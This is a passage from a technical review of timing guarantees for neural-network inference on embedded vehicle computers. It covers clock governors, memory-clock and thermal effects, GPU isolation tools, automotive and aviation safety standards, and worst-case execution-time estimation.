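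Real networks are harder to predict because the CPU and GPU work on them together. For each layer, Chen and colleagues apply the formula to the CPU and GPU separately, then add a term for how their work overlaps. The term is negative when the CPU prepares later work while the GPU is still computing, and positive when the GPU waits for a slow CPU. In their tests on Jetson boards, its size could exceed 60% of a layer's total time.

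They also found that methods that assume the clocks stay as they were during testing mispredicted inference time by 44.5% on average for image networks and 39.5% for small language models. Measuring every combination of CPU and GPU speed avoids this error but takes too long. Their AGX Orin had 319 combinations, which took 43 minutes to test for ResNet50 and 304 hours for a language model with seven billion parameters.

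FLAME predicts inference time after measuring a small sample of clock speed combinations for a few minutes, with an average error below about 8%. A governor built on FLAME chooses the most efficient pair of clock speeds predicted to meet the deadline. It improved power efficiency by 23% and on-time performance by 4% compared with zTT, an earlier governor that learns its settings by trial and error.

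### What happens when the model omits the memory clock

FLAME predicts execution time from the CPU and GPU clocks and treats memory delays as part of the constant b. On Jetson boards the memory has its own clock, and Kang (2026), in *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State*, tested the effect of changing it. The Orin NX and the Orin Nano each offer four fixed memory speeds. The standard 15 W mode sets the memory to 2,133 MHz and the 25 W mode sets it to 3,199 MHz, and these speeds stayed the same under every load tested. A developer who times a network in the 25 W mode and then ships the product in the 15 W mode therefore raises b without changing any software.

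Kang compared two ways of choosing the GPU clock for MobileNetV2 on an Orin NX with the memory at 2,133 MHz. Both picked the lowest GPU clock whose predicted time, plus a 3.5% safety margin, met the deadline. One used values of k and b measured with the memory at 3,199 MHz, while the other used values remeasured at 2,133 MHz, which took tests at only two GPU speeds.

| Deadline | GPU clock chosen, old memory speed | Late runs | GPU clock chosen, actual memory speed | Late runs |
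|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 ms | 1,122 MHz | 28.4% | 1,173 MHz | 0.81% |
| 4.8 ms | 1,020 MHz | 27.5% | 1,173 MHz | 0.16% |
| 5.0 ms | 918 MHz | 24.8% | 1,122 MHz | 0.08% |

The old values did worse in other tests. With them, every run on the smaller Orin Nano missed a 9 ms deadline, compared with 0.1% of runs with the new values. On the Orin NX, the detector YOLOv8s missed a 30 ms deadline in 86% of runs with the old values and never with the new ones. The predictions were off by only a few hundred microseconds, but with fixed clocks and no competing tasks, at least 99% of runs finished within about 2% of the median. A prediction that is slightly too low can therefore put most runs just past the deadline.

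The higher GPU clocks increased energy use per run by 1% to 3%. The opposite mistake, measuring with slow memory and then running with fast memory, caused few late runs but kept the GPU clock higher than necessary.

Adding the memory clock to the formula as another inverse term made predictions worse for three of the four programs Kang tried. One matrix multiplication program, which hardly uses main memory, ran 9% faster on the Orin Nano with the memory at 2,133 MHz than at 3,199 MHz. Kang therefore recommends measuring each network at each memory speed it will use.

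These results apply to governors without feedback, but FLAME also adjusts its predictions based on recent runs. Kang tested a governor with this kind of feedback. At the 4.8 and 5.0 ms deadlines, it found a suitable clock within eight runs and missed at most six deadlines while doing so. At the 4.6 ms deadline, it never settled and switched between the two highest clocks 13 to 15 times in 2,000 runs. Feedback therefore limits the harm from a wrong model to a few late runs at the start, except when the deadline leaves almost no slack.

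After the governor sends a command to change the clock speed, the CPU takes about 1 ms to reach the new speed, the GPU 5 ms and the memory 8 ms. Until then, they continue at the old speed. When deadlines are around 5 ms, raising the clock is too late to help a run that is already slow, but it can help the next one. When Kang raised the memory clock after the first late run, the network was on time again within one to three runs. If a driving network takes 70 ms, a faster clock can still help the current run, since an 8 ms delay is only about a tenth of it.

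The board's own readings of its memory clock can mislead engineers. The file that reports the clock speed showed changes about 5 ms after they happened. In other cases, it showed the speed Kang had requested while another part of the system was overriding that request.

Late runs also came in clusters. Kang ran MobileNetV2 100,000 times on an Orin Nano while two CPU cores wrote continuously to memory, and set the deadline so that exactly 100 runs were late. A late run came right after another late run 74% of the time, compared with the 0.1% that would be expected if late runs were independent. The late runs fell into 26 bursts, the longest of which had 16 runs.

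At ten runs a second, 16 late results in a row would leave a vehicle without a timely result for 1.6 s, even though only 0.1% of all runs were late. But if each burst comes from a fixed-length stall, a network that runs less often would miss fewer deadlines in a row. Kang found no cause for the bursts, and temperature and memory use were normal during them. The bursts also occurred when no other program was using the memory, with a repeat rate of 54%.

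### When another network shares the GPU

Kang then ran a second vision network, ViT-Small, ten times a second in a separate process on the Orin NX. MobileNetV2 ran 33 times a second, and its median time hardly changed. At the highest clock it fell by about 7%, because the other network kept the GPU from entering its idle state. However, 10% to 14% of runs had to wait for the other network and took several milliseconds longer, which the median doesn't show.

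The chosen GPU clock was 510 MHz whether or not the values of k and b matched the memory speed. At that clock, the network missed a 9 ms deadline in 24% of runs and a 12 ms deadline in 20%. The same competing workload affected a language model more. Its median time per token rose only from 26.1 to 26.8 ms, but 31% of tokens took about 42 ms.

Kang's remedy was to run the network 200 times alongside a competing workload at the highest GPU clock and measure the gap between the slowest run and the median. The governor adds this gap to its predicted inference time as a safety margin, and increases the margin at lower clocks because the competing workload also occupies the GPU for longer. For a 12 ms deadline, the governor selected 918 MHz, and 0.22% of runs missed the deadline.

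The margin was less reliable when Kang restarted the competitor and measured again. In two of eight trials, the 200 test runs happened to include no very slow ones, so the governor chose 816 MHz and about 3% of runs were late, above Kang's limit of 2%. With a further fixed margin, the governor chose 918 MHz in all ten new trials. An average of 1.2% of runs were late, though the share still reached 2.9% in single trials. At 1,020 MHz, one clock step higher, none of eight trials had a late run.

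Kang tested only two boards from one family and one type of competing workload, and the measured margin holds only while that same workload is running. A car that runs dozens of networks in changing combinations would need many more measurements.

### How heat forces the clocks down

The chip can maintain these clock speeds only if it stays cool enough. The governor reads temperature sensors across the chip and lowers clock speeds and voltage in steps as the readings pass set limits, which is called thermal throttling. If the temperature keeps rising, the board shuts down. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) explains that carmakers can't simply turn throttling off, because that could damage the chip or push it outside the temperature range in which the car's functions are meant to be safe.

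Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a simple model in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* to predict when a chip will throttle. At constant power, a chip's temperature eventually settles at the air temperature plus its power times its thermal resistance, a measure of how poorly heat escapes. They assume a sealed enclosure with a resistance of 2 °C per watt and a chip that draws 25 W under full load, so the chip settles at 50 °C above the air temperature. It starts to throttle at 90 °C, so it can't sustain full load when the air is hotter than 40 °C.

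In 45 °C air, the chip heats up towards 95 °C and, starting from idle, reaches 90 °C in about a minute. Throttling then cuts its power to 15 W, so it cools towards 75 °C. The clocks recover when it reaches 85 °C, about 12 s later, and the cycle repeats. In 55 °C air, the throttled chip cools towards 85 °C but never quite reaches it, so the clocks don't recover.

Roy and colleagues simulated a robot with such a chip running its largest object detector on every frame for two minutes. The robot went 12.5 s without a timely detection at 45 °C and 91 s at 55 °C. Their deadline was so strict that the large detector missed it about half the time even on a cool chip. Throttling did little harm when the deadline was 25% longer.

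The closest measurement on real hardware is from *ThermE* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026), in which a Jetson AGX Orin ran a language model for two and a half hours in a chamber at 48 °C. The clocks held steady for 22 minutes while the chip warmed to 98.6 °C. The board then cut the GPU clock by 6.7% and, a minute and a half later, the CPU clock by 3.5%. More cuts followed, and the clocks recovered only after a restart.

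From minute 45 onwards, the model took 2.4 times as long as normal to produce its first token, but only 1.1 times as long for each later one. A test of a few minutes would have missed this slowdown. Reading the prompt is mostly computation, while later tokens depend more on memory bandwidth, which probably explains part of the difference between the first token and later ones. In terms of the formula, a network with a large k loses more time when the clock drops than one with a large b.

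The CPU and GPU also heat each other because they share one heat sink. When Lu and colleagues loaded only the GPU, the CPU warmed by 0.86 °C for every degree the GPU gained. A busy neural network on the GPU can therefore slow the tracking and control programs on the CPU, even if those programs do no extra work. Lu and colleagues tested in hot conditions because computers in self-driving vehicles often sit in a closed trunk, where direct sunlight can heat the air to 61–80 °C.

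Other sustained tests from 2026 show that throttling depends heavily on the load and the cooling. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) used a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer, and a Jetson to run models that answer questions about images. The cucumber-measuring system ran without trouble on a different Raspberry Pi. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) tested a traffic sign recognition system on an Orin Nano during a 26 km drive.

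| Test | Highest chip temperature | Effect of heat |
|---|---|---|
| Language model on AGX Orin in a 48 °C chamber (Lu and colleagues) | near 99 °C | clock cuts from minute 22 |
| Image questions on Raspberry Pi's CPU (*Seeing at the Edge*) | 86 °C | 24% slower, throttling after 14–17 minutes |
| Image questions on a Jetson (*Seeing at the Edge*) | 65 °C | none |
| Cucumber detection on Raspberry Pi 4 in 21 °C air (*CucumberVision at the Edge*) | 53 °C | none in 30 minutes |
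| Traffic signs on Orin Nano in an air-conditioned car (Mishra and colleagues) | 51 °C | none in 55 minutes |

Roy and colleagues also cite an outdoor test of an AGX Orin in an enclosure set to 40 °C. The board throttled under an artificial stress program but not under a YOLOv8 detector, which drew about half the power. Ordinary perception may never make a well-cooled board throttle, though a large model in a hot trunk may do so in less than half an hour.

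In the car test, the board stayed about 6 °C cooler than in the laboratory, but detection and tracking took 66 ms instead of 37 ms, and classifying a sign took 35 ms instead of 22 ms. Mishra and colleagues think that camera capture, data logging and clock scaling contributed, but they did not measure the effects separately. The governor can lower clock speeds to save power, so a cool chip isn't necessarily running at full speed.

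Published work seems to lack direct measurements of throttling on a drone in flight. The survey by Grover and colleagues repeats reports from other kinds of robots and devices that mixed workloads can lose up to 60% of their initial speed once a board heats up. It also gives an estimate that an extra 10 to 15 W of computing shortens a drone's flight by several minutes.

### Fixed clocks or a governor

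Engineers can fix the clocks at their maximum or let a governor adjust them. Fixed clocks make timing predictable. In Kang's tests of 100,000 runs on the Orin Nano, 99.99% of runs finished within about 14% of the median, even with other programs writing to memory. An engineer who fixes the clocks needs only measurements in the mode that the vehicle will use, not a formula for execution time.

For one small network, the maximum GPU clock used up to 9 mJ more per run than the lowest clock that met the deadline. At 33 runs a second, that is at most about 0.3 W, far less than the 10 to 15 W that would shorten a drone's flight by minutes. The extra power grows when many networks keep the chip busy, and Prashanthi and colleagues found that the fastest mode exceeded most of the power budgets they considered.

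Heat is a stronger reason to avoid maximum clock speeds, because throttling lowers the clocks whatever their setting. In Lu's chamber, the clocks held steady for only 22 minutes. Fixing them at a lower speed can keep them constant for a whole trip. Lu and colleagues found that a setting using 36% less power more than doubled the time before the chip reached the throttling range, and made each token after the first only 17% slower.

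A governor can do better if its model of the chip is accurate. Lu and colleagues built ThermE, a system that forecasts temperature and adjusts the clocks and workload. In a 65 °C chamber, 5.7% of requests ran late under ThermE, compared with 12.3% under the best alternative. In simulations by Roy and colleagues at 45 °C, the chip throttled 11–13% of the time when software switched to smaller detectors only after latency had risen. When the software used a temperature forecast, the chip never throttled.

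The forecast depended on knowing the chip's thermal resistance and how fast it heats. A simpler rule, which stopped using the largest detector above 88 °C, also prevented throttling on the chip it was set for. Under the same rule, a chip with 20% higher thermal resistance throttled up to 29% of the time in 55 °C air. In a car several years old, dust in a fan or a worn thermal pad could raise thermal resistance by that much.

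The evidence favours fixed clocks for a network that affects safety, set to a speed that the cooling can sustain in the hottest air the vehicle will meet. A governor is easier to justify when the deadline leaves slack, an occasional late result does no harm, or the battery is small. Even then, it should use measurements made at the right memory speed and with the other tasks running.

Neither approach can replace adequate cooling. *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS* (2026) tuned a governor for a board without a fan and eliminated throttling in its main tests. Further trials suggested that this works only in air below about 27 °C. In warmer air, even the lowest clock setting heated the chip past its limit.

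## The case for isolating tasks and bounding the worst case

Engineers who favour isolation argue that if a car must brake within a certain time of a pedestrian stepping out, the detector's result has to arrive within a known limit. That limit must hold even at a crowded junction on a hot day with every other program busy. Averages from test drives can't establish that limit, because an average barely changes when one frame in a thousand is late. The late frames also tend to come from the scenes with the most people and cars, because some detectors do more work there.

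This view is firmest in aviation. *Separation of functional and time interference concerns for efficient AMC 20-193 compliance* starts from the premise that missing a timing requirement can contribute to the failure of the whole system, which is why certification covers timing.

Once every task has a firm WCET, arithmetic gives a limit for the whole set. Zhang and Mueller, in *curtSCHED*, use a standard formula for tasks that share a processor by priority:

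W(t) = e + Σ ⌈t/pⱼ⌉ × eⱼ

Here e is the task's own WCET, and the brackets mean rounding up. Each more urgent task j starts once every pⱼ milliseconds and needs at most eⱼ milliseconds of processor time. W(t) is therefore the most processor time that the task and all more urgent tasks can need in the first t milliseconds. The task is certain to finish by the first t at which W(t) ≤ t.

Suppose a pedestrian detector needs at most 10 ms every 33 ms. A traffic-sign network needs at most 25 ms every 100 ms and runs only when the detector doesn't. The detector can start at most twice in 45 ms, so the sign network always finishes within 25 + 2 × 10 = 45 ms. But if the detector sometimes needs 30 ms for many frames in a row, the two networks together need more time than the processor has, and sign recognition falls behind. The formula's bound holds only if the worst-case execution times (WCETs) in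 it are correct, and isolation is meant to stop them from growing when other tasks compete for a shared chip.

### What the safety rules ask for

The main safety standard for cars is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization. Developers assign each safety function an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Zhang and Mueller expect pedestrian detection to need level D and traffic-sign recognition perhaps only level B.

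When functions with different safety levels share a computer, developers can build all of them to the strictest level, which is expensive, or show "freedom from interference" between them. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, quotes the definition of this term, which requires that no failure of one element cascade into another and so violate a safety requirement. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 counted only failures that spread within one vehicle system, while the 2018 edition also counts those that spread between systems.

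*Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), a white paper from the software tool maker TASKING, lists three types of interference that the standard covers: timing and execution, memory, and the exchange of information. A media player that delays the pedestrian detector would cause timing interference. A component also breaks the rule by interfering with one of the same or a lower safety level, as Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* points out.

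The aviation guidance is more specific about chips. *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers processors with two or more active cores that run software of the three most critical levels. EASA uses the term "interference channel" for any property of the platform that can let one program disturb another, such as a shared cache, shared memory or the connections between cores. The manufacturer must find these channels, choose a remedy for each, and verify that it works. It must also show that the software's total worst-case demand never exceeds what the chip can supply.

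How the manufacturer may determine WCET depends on how well the platform isolates programs. If the platform has "robust partitioning", no program can use more than its share of time, memory or other resources, whatever runs on the other cores, so engineers may time each program alone. Without it, they may time a program alone only if they have shown that nothing else can slow it. For every other program, they have to find the WCET by analysis and confirm it by tests on the real chip with all the software running. EASA discourages relying on simulation, because chipmakers keep the inner workings of their processors secret and a simulator may not reproduce them.

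EASA also warns that automatic clock changes may be undesirable on cores running safety-critical software, which agrees with the case for fixed clocks. It exempts graphics processors controlled by another core if only conventional data buses connect them to the rest of the system. A GPU that shares main memory with the CPU, as on a Jetson, does not seem to qualify for this exemption.

The American counterpart, the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), has nearly identical definitions and objectives. Neither document is binding. EASA calls its text one acceptable way to comply, and the FAA states that its circular does not have the force of law. Both apply to certified aircraft. A small quadrotor usually flies without a type certificate, so its designers can use the guidance as a model but don't have to meet it before flying.

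In December 2024, ISO added a separate specification for AI in cars, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800. It covers hardware faults, design errors and "output insufficiencies", which roughly means poor results from a network that is working as built. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component, control the quality of its training data, choose protective measures in the design, monitor the system on the road, and assemble the evidence into an argument that it is safe. None of the main headings concerns execution time, though one covers how to apply ISO 26262 to AI. The requirement that a network finish on time despite other tasks on the same computer therefore still comes mostly from ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 may change soon, since ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

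### Reserved cores, time slices and preemption

The simplest method is to reserve CPU cores. The operating system ties a critical program to certain cores and keeps everything else off them, so the program never waits for a core or loses its data from the core's private cache. Where critical programs share a core, the operating system chooses which one to run by fixed priority. In BWLOCK++, for example, Ali and Yun reserved one core for all the real-time tasks and left the others to ordinary software.

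A reserved core still shares the outer cache, main memory and the GPU with the rest of the chip. This may explain why reserving five cores helped only slightly in the DRIVE Orin X forum case.

The GPU driver already gives processes time slices in turn. Zhang and Mueller add that higher-priority entries in the driver's list can get several slots per round, and that an idle process gives up its turn. Engineers can use time slices to limit how long a network waits only if they know how many other processes there are. For example, a network that needs 10 ms of GPU time takes about 40 ms beside three busy competitors and about 60 ms beside five.

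Preemption would shorten the wait, but a programmer can't interrupt a running kernel, and raising a stream's priority changes only which kernel starts next.

Researchers have found several ways around this:

- Wang and colleagues built GCAPS to add preemption by priority to the driver of NVIDIA's embedded chips. An urgent process then waits only for the switch between processes.
- Han and colleagues abort the running kernel and start it again later, as Zhang and Mueller explain. This is safe because a neural network's kernels give the same output when repeated, but the work done before the interruption is lost.
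- Programmers can split work into short kernels and let the urgent task run between them.

Zhang and Mueller object to changing the driver because NVIDIA's driver is mostly proprietary and each new version can break the change. Using short kernels doesn't require changing the driver, and detectors mostly have short kernels already. In one profile of a YOLO detector, three sample kernels took 0.03, 0.36 and 1.4 ms.

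### Dividing the GPU among tasks

Time slicing still gives the whole GPU to one process at a time, even if that process can use only a fraction of the cores. Several tools divide the GPU so that tasks can run side by side. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the main ones on a server GPU.

Under the Multi-Process Service (MPS), a server program holds the only connection to the GPU, and the other processes submit their work through it. An engineer can limit each process to a percentage of the GPU's groups of cores, but the processes still share the GPU's large cache and memory bandwidth. If one process causes a fatal GPU error, kernels from the others fail too.

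Green Contexts, which NVIDIA introduced in 2024, do something similar inside a program. They tie kernels to a fixed set of core groups but do not divide the cache or memory bandwidth.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU's hardware into instances, each with its own core groups, part of the cache and main memory, and path to that memory. Schieffer and colleagues found that the smallest instance on an H100 server GPU reached 13% of the whole GPU's memory bandwidth, close to the eighth of the memory system that NVIDIA assigns to it. A task in another instance therefore can't take that bandwidth, as it can under MPS.

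Even MIG leaves some hardware shared. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (Ting, Chou and colleagues, 2025) lists two examples from earlier studies: the link between the GPU and the rest of a server, and the last level of the translation lookaside buffer, a small store that the GPU uses to convert a program's memory addresses into physical ones. When the buffer is full, new entries replace old ones, so a program that accesses scattered addresses across a large area of memory can slow its neighbours' memory accesses even though each program has its own memory.

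The Orin boards do not offer Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), but NVIDIA lists it in the specifications for Jetson Thor, Orin's successor for robots. The company has also advertised separate computing domains for the car version since it announced the chip in 2022. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* treats edge devices in general as lacking MIG, which is no longer true of the newest chips. There seem to be no published timing tests of Thor's partitions with driving software.

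### Holding back the CPU's memory traffic

None of these GPU tools stops a program on the CPU from using up the memory bandwidth that a GPU kernel needs. BWLOCK++ does this in software, and works as follows:

1. A program launches an urgent GPU kernel. BWLOCK++ intercepts the call and alerts the operating system, which raises the program to the highest priority so that nothing interrupts it on its reserved core.
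2. The operating system gives every other core a memory budget for each millisecond. A counter in the processor tracks how much data the core fetches.
3. A core that uses up its budget has to idle until the next millisecond begins.
4. When the kernel finishes, the operating system lifts the limits.

A budget of 1 gigabyte per second allows a core to move 1 megabyte each millisecond. Ali and Yun found the right budget for each GPU program by starting at 1 gigabyte per second and repeatedly halving it while measuring the program's slowdown. With BWLOCK++, the histogram program ran almost as fast alongside memory-heavy programs as it did alone.

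Memory budgets slow the other programs, and Linux's standard scheduler made this worse because it gives the next turn to the task that has run least. A memory-heavy task runs only briefly before it uses up its budget and the core has to idle, so the scheduler kept choosing that task and the core kept idling. In a test with one memory-heavy and one compute-heavy task on the same core, the memory-heavy task got 75% of the turns. Ali and Yun changed the scheduler to count forced idling as running time, which cut total idling by 39% on average, and by 62% when they counted idle time at three times its actual length.

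BWLOCK++ protects only the GPU's work, so it wouldn't have solved the problem on the desktop computer, where a language model running on the GPU slowed the robot tasks on the CPU. An earlier system, SiGAMMA, protects CPU tasks by filling the GPU with a high-priority kernel that spins without doing useful work. BWLOCK++ also needs documented counters to limit CPU cores. Ali and Yun switched off two of the Jetson's six cores because they could find no public description of the counters for those cores.

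A stricter method, GPUGuard, lets only one task at a time use main memory. It gives stronger guarantees, but Ali and Yun note that programmers may have to restructure their code to separate computation from memory access.

### Time budgets

Zhang and Mueller built curtSCHED for a car that trains a network on new road scenes while the same GPU runs its detectors. Training can take minutes or hours, but the detectors have to finish a run for each camera frame.

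The method divides time into frames of 33.3 ms to match a camera that takes 30 images a second. Software on the CPU intercepts every kernel before it reaches the GPU. In each frame, the pedestrian detector's kernels go first and the sign network's second, while training kernels wait in a queue. When both detectors have finished, a background program called a deferrable server calculates how much of the frame is left. It predicts how long the next training kernel will run and launches it only if it should finish in the remaining time. Otherwise the kernel waits for the next frame.

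This makes the GPU's lack of preemption a smaller problem. A training kernel can't be interrupted, but it starts only if it should finish before the next image arrives. If 6 ms remain and the next kernel should take 1.4 ms, it runs. If only 1 ms remains, the GPU stays idle until the image arrives.

The predictions come from a statistical model that Zhang and Mueller fit to recorded kernel times. Its confidence level is set to 95%, so some kernels will run longer than predicted. Without curtSCHED, training beside a detector cut the detector's speed to less than half on a range of GPUs. Zhang and Mueller report that curtSCHED missed at most 0.15% of deadlines, compared with 1.6% for an earlier method that divided the GPU's core groups between the two tasks.

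Their other figures do not fit this result. The detector averaged 27.6 images a second, which is 8% below the target of 30, but losing 0.15% of images would lower the rate only to 29.95. They argue that the car can tolerate three lost images in any 30 because neighbouring images are alike. But an average of 27.6 doesn't show that every run of 30 images lost no more than three, because a burst of eight lost images followed by a long stretch with none lost could give the same average.

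Some of the lateness in their early tests had nothing to do with the GPU, so even a perfect GPU partition would not have fixed it. They missed between 1% and 3.2% of deadlines until they traced the delays to a routine that returns memory to the operating system after each image. The routine occasionally took 100 to 1,000 times as long as usual, so they replaced it with a fixed pool of memory that the program reuses.

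| Tool | What it keeps for the critical task | What other tasks can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved CPU cores | core time, private cache | outer cache, memory bandwidth, GPU |
| GPU time slices | the GPU's cores during each turn | length of the wait between turns, memory bandwidth |
| MPS or Green Contexts | a share of the GPU's cores | GPU cache, memory bandwidth |
| MIG | GPU cores, cache and memory bandwidth | power, some address translation |
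| BWLOCK++ | memory bandwidth against CPU programs | other GPU tasks, unless they take turns |
| curtSCHED | GPU time in each frame | memory bandwidth, kernels that overrun |

Engineers can combine these tools, and a car that relied on isolation would need several of them. None of them reserves power or stops the heat from one task from slowing another.

### How well isolation holds in tests

The most direct test on vehicle-type hardware is in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (January 2026). Martín, Flich and Hernández first measured how fast six image networks could run without a late result. They raised the rate until an inference failed to finish before the next one was due, then repeated the highest safe rate in three batches of 1,000 runs. In the main experiment, one process ran a network at this maximum rate while a second process ran the same network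 at increasing rates. If the isolation worked, the second process would not affect the first.

On the Jetson Orin Nano, dividing the GPU between two processes did not prevent late results. Green Contexts gave each process four of the GPU's eight core groups, but results were still late, and the pattern was much the same for three networks of very different sizes. Power use caused the delays. With both halves of the GPU busy, the board drew close to its maximum of 20 W, and the GPU clock, which both processes shared, suddenly fell to about half its top speed.

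They then moved to the larger AGX Orin, which can use up to 50 W. They kept four core groups per process and fixed the clock at 1.02 GHz, the Nano's maximum. Isolation was now nearly ideal, even when the second process was overloaded. When four processes filled all 16 core groups, the clock again held steady. Green Contexts then performed about as well as MIG had on a server GPU.

Shared power also weakens the isolation that hardware partitions provide. Schieffer and colleagues trained a small language model on an H100 GPU rated for up to 700 W. One copy on the full GPU drew 500 to 650 W and never throttled. Seven copies, each in its own MIG instance, together exceeded 700 W, and the clocks dropped periodically for all of them. In EASA's terms, the power supply is an interference channel, and on a small drone board it is probably the hardest one to eliminate.

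The Jetson tests have limits that matter for a safety argument. The competing process always ran the same image classifier, and nothing on the CPU was writing heavily to memory. Green Contexts don't protect memory bandwidth, so a memory-heavy CPU program might have made the AGX Orin's good result worse. Ali and Yun tested that kind of interference, but they didn't test power or run any neural networks. No published test seems to combine the conditions a car's computer would face at once: several different networks, a busy CPU, a hot chip and a power cap.

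Still, the evidence for isolation is stronger than the failure on the Nano suggests. The researchers identified the cause, and an engineer could have avoided the failure by locking the clock speed low enough for both networks to stay under 20 W. The networks would then have run more slowly but predictably.

### Why a measured maximum is not a proven bound

The times in these tests are all measured, and a measured maximum is stronger evidence when it comes from more runs. If the chance of a late run is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 runs without a late one, an engineer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 3 runs in 10,000 are late.

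At ten runs a second, those 10,000 runs take 17 minutes, and a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean a late result about every 6 minutes. Showing in the same way that fewer than one run in a billion is late would take about nine and a half years of testing without a late run, with the right mixture of traffic, temperature and competing programs throughout.

A proven bound on running time holds even if testing never hits the slowest case. To find one, the engineer analyses every path the program can take, uses a model of the processor to find the longest possible time for each step, and adds up the slowest path. This is hard even for a CPU. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* explains that an instruction's time depends on what the processor did before it and, on a multi-core chip, on what the other cores are doing. An analysis that has to assume the worst at every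 step can give a limit many times longer than any real run.

The difficulty is greater for a GPU because NVIDIA does not publish how its internal schedulers order and place work. Zhang and Mueller cite researchers who have had to infer the rules from experiments. The formula at the start of this section can be used to prove that a schedule works if each kernel stays within a stated time, but those times still come from measurement.

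Extreme-value estimates try to narrow this gap. They use the slowest recorded runs to predict still slower ones, much as engineers use flood records to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years. One version keeps only the runs that exceed a high threshold u and fits a curve to how far they exceed it:

P(T > u + y) = q × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The left side is the probability that a run exceeds the threshold by more than y, and q is the share of runs that exceed it at all. The parameter σ sets the scale of the excess. The parameter ξ describes the tail, and a larger ξ means that very long runs are more common. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential decay, q × e^(−y/σ).

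Suppose an engineer has timed a network 10,000 times, and 100 of the runs took longer than 80 ms, exceeding it by 4 ms on average. With ξ = 0, an estimated one run in a billion takes longer than 145 ms. With ξ = 0.2 and the same average excess, that threshold rises to 466 ms. Only the first estimate fits within a 350 ms budget like Sony Honda's. But with only 100 slow runs, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the engineer can hardly tell the two cases apart from these measurements.

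Extreme-value estimation also assumes that the runs are roughly independent and that conditions on the road resemble those in the test. Kang's measurements on the Orin Nano cast doubt on the first assumption, since late runs came in bursts. A software update that adds a program can invalidate the second. The estimates can therefore show that a system is *not* good enough and help set a margin, but they can't replace isolation. They work best after engineers have removed the interference, because the remaining variation is then more regular.

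Statistical guarantees also fail when an attacker chooses the input. A sample of ordinary road scenes shows how often slow scenes occur by chance, which is irrelevant if someone designs a sign or pattern to slow the network. The vulnerable steps are those whose running time depends on the scene, such as sorting through candidate objects. A firm cap on the number of candidates would bound the time these steps take for any scene, but the program might then discard a real object.

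### The cost in idle hardware

The main objection to reserving time for the worst case is that the hardware sits idle most of the time. For LaneNet, the lane-marking network, the reservation would be more than twice the time within which 95% of its runs finish.

Dividing the GPU sets a fixed limit on inference time, but the designer gives up a faster average. On the Orin Nano, the image network ConvNeXt-Large could run 33 times a second with the whole GPU but only 18 times with half of it, so the time allowed for one inference rose from 30 to 56 ms. Two halves together process 36 images a second, so no capacity is lost while both are busy. But when one half is idle, the network in the other half still takes up to 56 ms.

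MIG adds waste because its partitions come only in certain sizes. When Schieffer and colleagues split the H100 into seven instances, 15% of its core groups were left unassigned. Chips that assign each network to a fixed set of small tiles have a similar trade-off.

Supporters of isolation reply that other work can use the critical task's reserved time once that task has finished. In curtSCHED, training uses whatever time the detectors leave over in each frame, and a car could use the same time to compress recordings or update its map. BWLOCK++ similarly restricts other programs only while an urgent kernel is running.

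This reply is stronger for time budgets than for hardware partitions. With time budgets, other tasks can use the unused milliseconds in every frame, but Ting and colleagues note that software can rebuild a MIG instance only when that instance is idle. A designer who wants the strongest isolation therefore recovers the least unused capacity.

Filling the gaps also uses more power. A chip that is idle half the time stays cooler and further below its power limit, and extra work removes that margin. On the Orin Nano, a second process using the other half of the GPU brought the clock speed down. If ordinary tasks use the slack, engineers therefore have to test the critical network with all the slack in use, at a clock speed the board can sustain with every core busy. On a drone, the extra work also shortens the flight, so some of the idle time may be worth keeping.

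## The case for adjusting the computation to the time available

Engineers who prefer to adjust the computation argue that the idle time in a worst-case schedule could be used to improve accuracy. If perception usually finishes in a third of its reserved time, the car could run a larger detector and recognise a pedestrian from farther away. Gog and colleagues built *D3* on this argument in 2022. They point out that the traffic scene affects both how long the software runs and how soon the car needs the answer. A fixed schedule has to fit the slowest run within the tightest deadline, although most frames involve neither.

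### Running times and deadlines that follow the traffic

The main evidence on running times is the Apollo recordings, from a car that had driven more than 108,000 miles. If 99th-percentile (p99) latency is 3.3 times the mean, a schedule that reserves the p99 time for every frame leaves about 70% of the reserved time idle on average. Running time depended on the scene for other tasks besides the traffic-light detector. Three object trackers slowed down in a simulator as more cars and pedestrians appeared. Prediction networks took longer the further ahead they forecast, and a faster car has to forecast further ahead.

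To show that deadlines vary too, Gog and colleagues used a real car and a replica of a pedestrian that stepped out in front of it. A car that travels at speed v, responds after a time t and brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of

d = v × t + v²/(2a)

They compared two detectors from one family, the fast EDet2 and the more accurate EDet6. In their later tests, EDet2 took 20 ms per frame and EDet6 took 262 ms. EDet2 could detect the pedestrian from 40 m away, and EDet6 from 72 m.

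| Speed | Distance to stop with EDet2 | Distance to stop with EDet6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s (25 km/h) | 7.66 m | 11.14 m |
| 17 m/s (61 km/h) | 43.43 m | about 52 m |

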